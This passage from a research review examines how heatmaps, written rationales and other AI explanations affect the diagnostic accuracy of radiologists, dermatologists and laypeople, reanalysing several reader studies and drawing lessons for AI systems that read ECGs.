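
Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. If the suggested finding was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed to signs that would be relevant to that finding. The researchers split the explanations at the median rating, so "right" and "wrong" in the table mean better or worse than the typical explanation.

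| Advice | Explanation | Researchers' label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Misleading | With text, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
| Wrong | Wrong | Revealing | Participants who rejected the advice found heatmaps more useful the less correct they were; this did not happen with text |
| Right | Wrong | Confusing | With text, participants were 6.6 points more accurate than with heatmaps and 5.7 points more accurate than with both |
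| Right | Right | Convincing | Participants were most likely to call the finding "definitely present" |

The first row describes an error that careful reading may not prevent. Suppose the AI suggests pneumonia and its explanation mentions an opacity at the base of the lung. The opacity is there, but it is a partly collapsed area of lung. A doctor who checks the explanation against the X-ray will see the opacity and may take it as confirmation of pneumonia.

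The second and third rows show how text and heatmaps differ. A nonsensical heatmap seems to have made participants more wary, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. They were more willing to accept the AI's suggestion when it came with a poor written explanation, and this helped only when the suggestion was right.

When the advice and its explanation were both right or both wrong, participants did best with text and a heatmap together. They were 6.3 points more accurate than participants with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those with text alone. (Another passage in the paper puts the gain over no explanation at 4.3 points.) When only one was right, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps alone and 3.9 points with text and heatmaps together, though the second drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

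The gain in the matched cases combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, so it is weaker evidence of error detection than it looks. It is unclear how large the gain over no explanation was when the advice was wrong. The overall gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, unlike some of the other effects. The results on wrong advice are based on about 24 X-rays (30% of 80), and the median split leaves even fewer for each kind of explanation.

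Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide to which format was safest. On average, they ranked text first and heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They also guessed that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. Participants may have handled wrong advice better with heatmaps partly because they distrusted them.

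### Three formats of advice for radiologists

Kayser's participants were not specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist typed diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short history and one or two CT or MRI images.

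The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was already old when the experiment ran in late 2025. The first was a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second was a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about 190 words on average. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

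In the table, a radiologist follows GPT-4 by giving the same diagnosis or, when GPT-4 gave a list, the first diagnosis on it. The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points, not significant | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
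| List of five | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | +2.5 points, not significant | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. The results support this in comparison with a list of diagnoses, but not in comparison with a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis at least twice as often when it came first in a list as when it came with the reasoning. They followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses (30%) when given the reasoning and 34 of 120 (28%) when given a single diagnosis without it.

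Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, but the entire lead came from cases that GPT-4 got right. Radiologists matched a correct GPT-4 diagnosis in 340 of 460 readings (73.9%) with the reasoning and 320 of 480 (66.7%) with a single diagnosis, which is the same 7.2-point difference.

Part of the lead arose because GPT-4 itself got 16 cases right instead of 15 when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. After controlling for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format. So the reasoning probably reduced under-reliance. But GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so simply agreeing with it more often would also have raised their accuracy.

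The radiologists also showed little sign of judging the reasoning itself. The published percentages fit only if half of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses came with flawed step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists followed these correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was flawed and 90.8% of the time when it was sound. The ECG readers in Siena similarly rated faulty explanations about as highly as correct ones.

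The list's poor result is surprising because seeing alternatives should encourage second thoughts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so readers stop looking beyond it. Junior doctors reading ECGs had done better with four computer diagnoses than with one, but the right answer was always among the four, whereas GPT-4's list omitted it in four of the 20 cases.

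Each group in these comparisons had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and nobody measured their unaided skill first, so one group may have been better from the start. There were also only four to seven cases in which the AI was wrong, and these cases were not the same in every format. Radiologists may have followed the list's wrong diagnoses more often partly because those diagnoses were more plausible.

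### Better arguments for wrong answers

Researchers in Seoul compared good explanations with poor ones from the same kind of system. Their study appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026 and is summarised in *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to the imaging company RT Medical, they worked first without AI and then with one of two randomly assigned models. One model was right on 76% of cases and the other on 27%.

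When the AI was wrong, a better-written rationale made readers more likely to accept its answer (odds ratio 1.71). A reader who would accept 40% of wrong answers with a weaker rationale would accept about 53% with a better one. Better rationales also made readers somewhat less likely to reject right answers (odds ratio 0.79). Expertise made readers less likely to accept wrong answers (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce the same 40% to about 26%.

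In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour in her chest wall. The AI wrongly diagnosed a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and described the mass's position and how strongly it took up contrast dye. The researchers rated this rationale 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers who saw it accepted the diagnosis.

The researchers did not randomly assign the quality of the rationales. A model may write its best arguments for plausible diagnoses, which readers would often accept without any argument. The odds ratio of 1.71 probably reflects both the quality of the rationale and the plausibility of the error.

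The more accurate model received only descriptions that radiologists had written, while the older, weaker model received the images. A persuasive explanation for a wrong diagnosis could therefore contain a radiologist's accurate observations, much like the "misleading" explanations in Kayser's experiment.

A small survey suggests the opposite about heatmaps. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, boxes, reports, chatbot answers and combinations of them. Half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false answers. Participants liked a box combined with a written report best, but 32% of the diagnoses they gave with it were false and another 20% were partly false. Each format was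 tested with only one right and one wrong diagnosis, so differences between formats could be due to the X-rays.

References may make written advice even more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with a language model that cited sources. When they judged that a cited source supported the answer, their relative AI reliance was 77% and their relative self-reliance was 35%. When they judged that none did, the figures were 34% and 92%. Physicians who already believed an answer may have been quicker to see support for it, so the citations probably did not cause the whole difference.

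### What could carry over to ECGs

Many users of an ECG system that explains its readings in writing would be emergency staff and junior doctors. They are more like Kayser's participants than like radiologists with more than a decade of experience, so they may well be similarly prone to accept a wrong reading that comes with a written explanation.

Wrong diagnoses supported by accurate reasons could be especially common on ECGs. For example, "ST elevation in V2 to V4" can be cited as a sign of infarction but also accurately describe a healthy young person's trace. Missing P waves are stronger evidence of atrial fibrillation, so written explanations might help clinicians catch false alarms for atrial fibrillation more often than false alarms for infarction.

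A written explanation can also accompany a normal reading, for which a Grad-CAM heatmap has little useful to show. If the model misses a subtle OMI, its explanation "no significant ST elevation" may still be true. That sentence could prompt a doctor to measure the ST segments again, or reassure a doctor who would otherwise have done so.

Showing text with a heatmap might help if the two can disagree. For example, text that cites leads V2 to V4 beside a heatmap that highlights aVL would be a useful warning. In some ECG systems, however, the language model writes its report from the Grad-CAM heatmaps, so the text would tend to match the heatmap even when both are wrong.

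Developers could run several tests before involving doctors, including one that checks whether the written explanation depends on the ECG. They could keep the diagnosis the same, swap in another patient's ECG and see whether the explanation changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some models answer questions about X-rays without using the X-ray, and one of them answered yes to all 197 questions it responded to.

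Researchers could also test an ECG system's explanations by keeping the ECG the same and changing the diagnosis the system has to explain. The network in Kayser's experiment chose a finding first and then wrote an explanation for it. If an ECG system can write equally fluent explanations for an infarction and a normal heart from the same trace, its explanations won't help clinicians notice when it has chosen the wrong diagnosis.

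The findings stated in an explanation need checking too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* reports that the model often justified wrong diagnoses with findings that did not exist, and cites rates of invented content between 35.5% and 63% in other radiology studies. Newer models may do better. Findings are easier to check on ECGs, because ordinary software can measure ST elevation, intervals and the regularity of the rhythm, and could flag a false statement before a doctor reads it. The software would not catch a true statement that supports a wrong diagnosis.

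Only a reader study can show how doctors respond to written explanations of AI ECG readings. Researchers could give different doctors the same ECG with the same wrong AI diagnosis, and randomly vary whether the diagnosis comes with no explanation, a true reason or a false one.

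## Dermatology experiments

Dermatologists examine suspicious spots through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows detail the naked eye misses. They have to tell melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer, from a nevus, a harmless mole. Doctors learn checklists for this. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* lists several, including the ABCD rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter) and the 7-point checklist. An explanation that names one of these features and outlines it on the image gives the dermatologist a specific feature to check. Explanations should therefore be more likely to expose wrong predictions in dermatology than in most other fields.

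Most developers have not used that advantage. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* included 26 papers on skin cancer tools with explanations. Of these, 17 used images as explanations, most often Grad-CAM heatmaps, and eight used text based on concepts that dermatologists know.

### Four kinds of support and a faulty AI

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, tested several ways of presenting the output of one neural network. Their 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, sorted images into seven diagnoses. They answered first alone and then with one of four kinds of support:

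- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from an archive
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis

The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The single probability of malignancy did not, which makes sense because it doesn't show which of the seven diagnoses is right. Similar images, the support closest to an explanation, didn't help either. Readers took an average of 16.5 seconds to answer with the images and 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and they opened fewer images as the test went on. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a post about the study, the researchers attributed this to mental laziness.

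The layout may also have been to blame. The display showed the four closest images for each diagnosis, 28 in all, and left readers to judge which group looked most like the lesion. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, where the software retrieved only six images per case, the accuracy of nine readers rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. The most common diagnosis among the six was right 89% of the time, so a reader could get a good prediction just by counting the diagnoses. The study had no group that saw only the prediction, so it is unknown how much the images themselves added.

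Tschandl and colleagues tested 155 participants with a deliberately faulty AI. For some images that the network had classified correctly, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median benefit of 9.5 points from the AI's support became a loss of 6.3 points, and both experts and novices lost accuracy.

These errors were probably harder to catch than natural ones. When a network makes a mistake, its top diagnosis often has a fairly low probability, and the right diagnosis may well rank second. With the unaltered probabilities, readers who stuck to a diagnosis that differed from the network's top one had usually picked the one ranked second or third. Moving a high probability from the right diagnosis to a random one would often push the right diagnosis below those ranks, so readers who had chosen it would lose that support. Tschandl and colleagues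 left open whether explanations would reduce the harm.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system to give the kind of reasons a dermatologist would. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with features from a fixed list, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion", and marked where each feature was. The system learned to detect these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features.

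This design partly addresses the worry about faithfulness, because the features named in the explanation are the ones that produced the diagnosis. But how the network decides that a feature is present is still hidden. The system outlines the relevant area using Grad-CAM, which has its usual weaknesses. The researchers chose outlines over coloured heatmaps because the dermatologists they consulted found that the colours hid the lesion. Physicians made a similar complaint about marks on ECGs.

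The experiment had three phases, at least two weeks apart, all with the same images:

1. Clinicians diagnosed the lesions alone, chose features from the list to justify each diagnosis, and marked them on the image.
2. They saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation.
3. They saw the AI's diagnosis with the named features, the outlines, and a note on whether the evidence for each feature was strong.

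Each clinician saw 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, and one repeat. The researchers didn't tell them that the lesions were the same each time. All 116 clinicians who finished specialised in dermatology, and 82 were board-certified.

| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
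| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis raised balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on nevi) significantly, by about 6 points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the last row means that clinicians caught 37.0% of the AI's errors without explanations and 32.1% with them. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.126), and the interval runs from about 1 point more errors caught with explanations to 11 points fewer. Each clinician saw only about three wrong predictions, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect.

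The AI's balanced accuracy was 81% on the test images. If it was right on the same share of the images the clinicians saw, the table implies that their agreement with its correct predictions rose from about 80.4% without explanations to 82.2% with them. In 100 diagnoses, the explanations would then have produced about 1.5 more correct answers where the AI was right and 0.9 more mistakes where it was wrong. The explanations may have made the AI slightly more persuasive, or the result may be due to chance.

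Clinicians could answer "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", but the researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis, which makes the harm hard to judge. If the AI called a melanoma a nevus and a clinician agreed but chose to excise it, the clinician was counted as accepting the error even though the cancer would be removed. An analysis of how often clinicians chose to leave in the melanomas that the AI missed would show whether the explanations endangered patients.

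### Confidence, trust and shared reasons

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25% and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.52%, both highly significant. These percentages make the changes sound bigger than they were. Based on the published averages, confidence rose from 7.5 without explanations to 7.8 with them on a ten-point scale, and trust rose from 6.7 to 7.0, an increase of about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%, in each.

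The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which gives extra weight to low starting scores. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 8 to 6, the average rating stays at 5, but the average change is +37.5%.

The phase with explanations also always came last. The clinicians were then seeing the lesions for the third time, so some of the extra confidence and trust could have come from familiarity with the images or the system. A comparison group that saw the diagnosis twice, both times without an explanation, would have shown how much came from familiarity.

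Trust rose slightly, but clinicians did not get better at catching errors. Trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the AI. They rated it 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. The display's warning that it lacked strong evidence made no difference to trust, which was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it had none. Doctors could have used the warning to decide when to be sceptical, but it seems that hardly any did.

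Because the clinicians had recorded their own reasons in the first phase, Chanda and colleagues could test whether trust was higher when the AI gave the same ones. They measured overlap as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2 \times \text{features both named}}{\text{features the clinician named} + \text{features the AI named}},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. If each names two features and they share one, the overlap is 0.5.

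Trust rose slightly with overlap (correlation 0.087). The correlation was stronger when the participant and the system had both diagnosed melanoma (0.23), and negative when both had diagnosed a nevus (−0.10). The system's usual explanation for a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, and many participants disagreed with that description.

The researchers included only images on which the clinician and the AI gave the same diagnosis. When that diagnosis is wrong, shared reasons mean that the same features misled both, and the overlap would make the clinician trust a mistake more. The correlation is therefore not evidence that clinicians treat an unfamiliar reason as a warning.

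Dermatologists would have had little reason to reject an AI diagnosis just because its reasons were unexpected. The reasons given by two clinicians who looked at the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28, almost the same as the overlap between a clinician and the AI (0.27). A dermatologist who rejected every diagnosis with unexpected reasons would therefore also have to reject most of their colleagues' diagnoses.

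### The eye-tracking study

A second experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), recorded where dermatologists looked. Each of the 76 participants diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then again at least two weeks later with explanations. Webcams tracked the eyes of 51 participants, and the other 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker.

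| Group | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Eye tracker (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

This time, explanations came with a significant gain of under 3 points in balanced accuracy. The researchers suggest that the gain appeared because the model was better than before, participants had fewer questions to answer, and the display showed only the explanation in which the model was most confident. But the phase with explanations again came second, so part of the gain could be due to practice.

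The better model has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features so that it can learn from images without labelled features. The diagnosis therefore no longer follows from the named features by a simple rule, and the system could in principle diagnose melanoma for one reason and display another.

The 25 dermatologists in the eye-tracker group made 400 diagnoses in each phase. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about nine more correct answers, and their disagreements with the AI fell from 58 to 45. If the AI's diagnoses were the same in both phases, the dermatologists must have accepted 11 more correct predictions and two more wrong ones, so the improvement came entirely from following good advice. Two more wrong predictions are too few to show harm.

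Dermatologists looked more closely at images when they disagreed with the AI. With the AI's diagnosis alone, they made 14.2 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per image when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, they made 16.7 and 22.7, which suggests that they did look at the extra material. A wrong prediction that matched a dermatologist's first impression would therefore get less scrutiny. Similarly, the neurosurgeons seldom asked for a heatmap when the AI agreed with them.

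For the cases where the AI was wrong, Chanda and colleagues report only that they found no significant difference between the phases. They say this in their analysis of eye movements, so they probably mean fixations, not accuracy.

### Laypeople and primary care doctors

Xu and colleagues, in the study since published in *Nature Medicine*, compared AI advice accompanied by several types of explanation with the same advice alone, and split the results by whether the AI was right. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or nevi. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

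| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each step that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. The heatmap had almost the same effect as the prediction alone, while the written explanation had the largest effect in both directions. The extra loss with the written explanation was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

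Text explanations still gave the best average, because the AI was right on 83% of the images. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. They would be better on average than the bare prediction for any model that is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)), if both kinds of error matter equally.

The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there. More often they cited signs that were unclear or only partly present. For example, when the AI called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, the explanation noted that one half didn't match the other. The same problem arose in the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, where accurate observations led doctors to accept a wrong diagnosis.

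In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the condition in each of 12 photographs and could list three possibilities. They seem to have coped better with errors. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians benefited from the AI whether or not it was right, and *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT, states that wrong advice did not mislead them. But Columbia University's summary, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that the effect of fluent text faded "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. Written explanations gave physicians no extra help. According to Digital Health Insights, their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the text and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that wasn't significant.

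Wrong advice might have done these physicians little harm simply because they had few correct diagnoses to abandon. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 across the group. If their unaided accuracy was the same on those cases, they would have started with the right diagnosis in only about 44. That leaves about 11 cases for each of the four kinds of support, too few to show that doctors resist persuasive text.

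The answer format may also have protected the physicians. With AI support, the share of cases in which they put the right diagnosis first rose by 21.5 percentage points, while the share in which they listed it anywhere among the three rose by 43.5. Physicians apparently often added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. A wrong suggestion in third place does little damage, but a doctor deciding whether to send a patient to the catheterisation laboratory can't list several answers.

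Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Wrong advice did more harm to both groups when they saw it first, whereas the cardiologists in Siena were more accurate overall when they saw the advice first.

Dermatologists who check a model's answers themselves can still be misled. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, they answered written questions and judged whether the model's citations supported each of its answers. This was a sensible test, since the model was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found support and 65.8% when they didn't. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help. But physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up when they judged that a citation supported the model's wrong one.

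### One lesion and twelve leads

A mole fits in one image, and most of its warning signs are each confined to one area. If a system outlines a group of dots at the edge and labels them as black dots, the dermatologist can look there and agree or disagree. Some ECG signs are just as local, such as the slurred start of the QRS complex in Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, but others are spread across several leads or beats. A doctor who suspects an infarction compares the ST segment with the baseline in several neighbouring leads, then looks for opposite changes in other leads. In atrial fibrillation, the spacing between beats is irregular, which highlighting a single beat can't show. An outline on an ECG therefore often covers only part of a criterion, and the reader has to find the rest.

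ECG readers may have an advantage over dermatologists in judging named features, because they can measure ST elevation or the width of a QRS complex. Two dermatologists can reasonably disagree about whether a mole is asymmetric, and the low overlap between clinicians suggests that they often do.

Developers could copy the first melanoma system and build an ECG model that detects named findings, then applies a rule to them. The explanation would match the model's reasoning, and a cardiologist could check each finding. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may be unable to use patterns that people don't notice. That could be a serious drawback for ECGs, because a main reason to use a neural network is to find the blocked arteries that the standard criteria miss. A model that estimates age or detects hidden disease would have no agreed list of findings to start from.

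Harmless results are hard to explain in both dermatology and electrocardiography. Most of the nevus features on the dermatologists' list amount to the absence of melanoma features, so there is as little to outline when the AI misses a melanoma as when it misses an infarction.

Heatmaps might be more useful in teaching than beside each diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues noticed from heatmaps that their network gave unusual weight to the skin around pigmented actinic keratoses, which are sun-induced growths. They inferred that the network was probably detecting sun damage, which doctors tend to overlook because they focus on the lesion. After the researchers taught this clue to 189 medical students, the students' accuracy on these growths rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The growths made up six of the 25 test images, so the improvement on them accounts for nearly all of the students' overall gain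 of about 4 percentage points.

Hicks and colleagues did something similar for ECGs when they turned their heatmaps into a formula for predicting a patient's sex. In both cases, researchers had time to study many images and check their idea against known answers, which a doctor with one patient and one heatmap can't do. A reader who has learned such a clue would also know what a heatmap for that diagnosis should look like, so they might be more likely to notice a wrong one.
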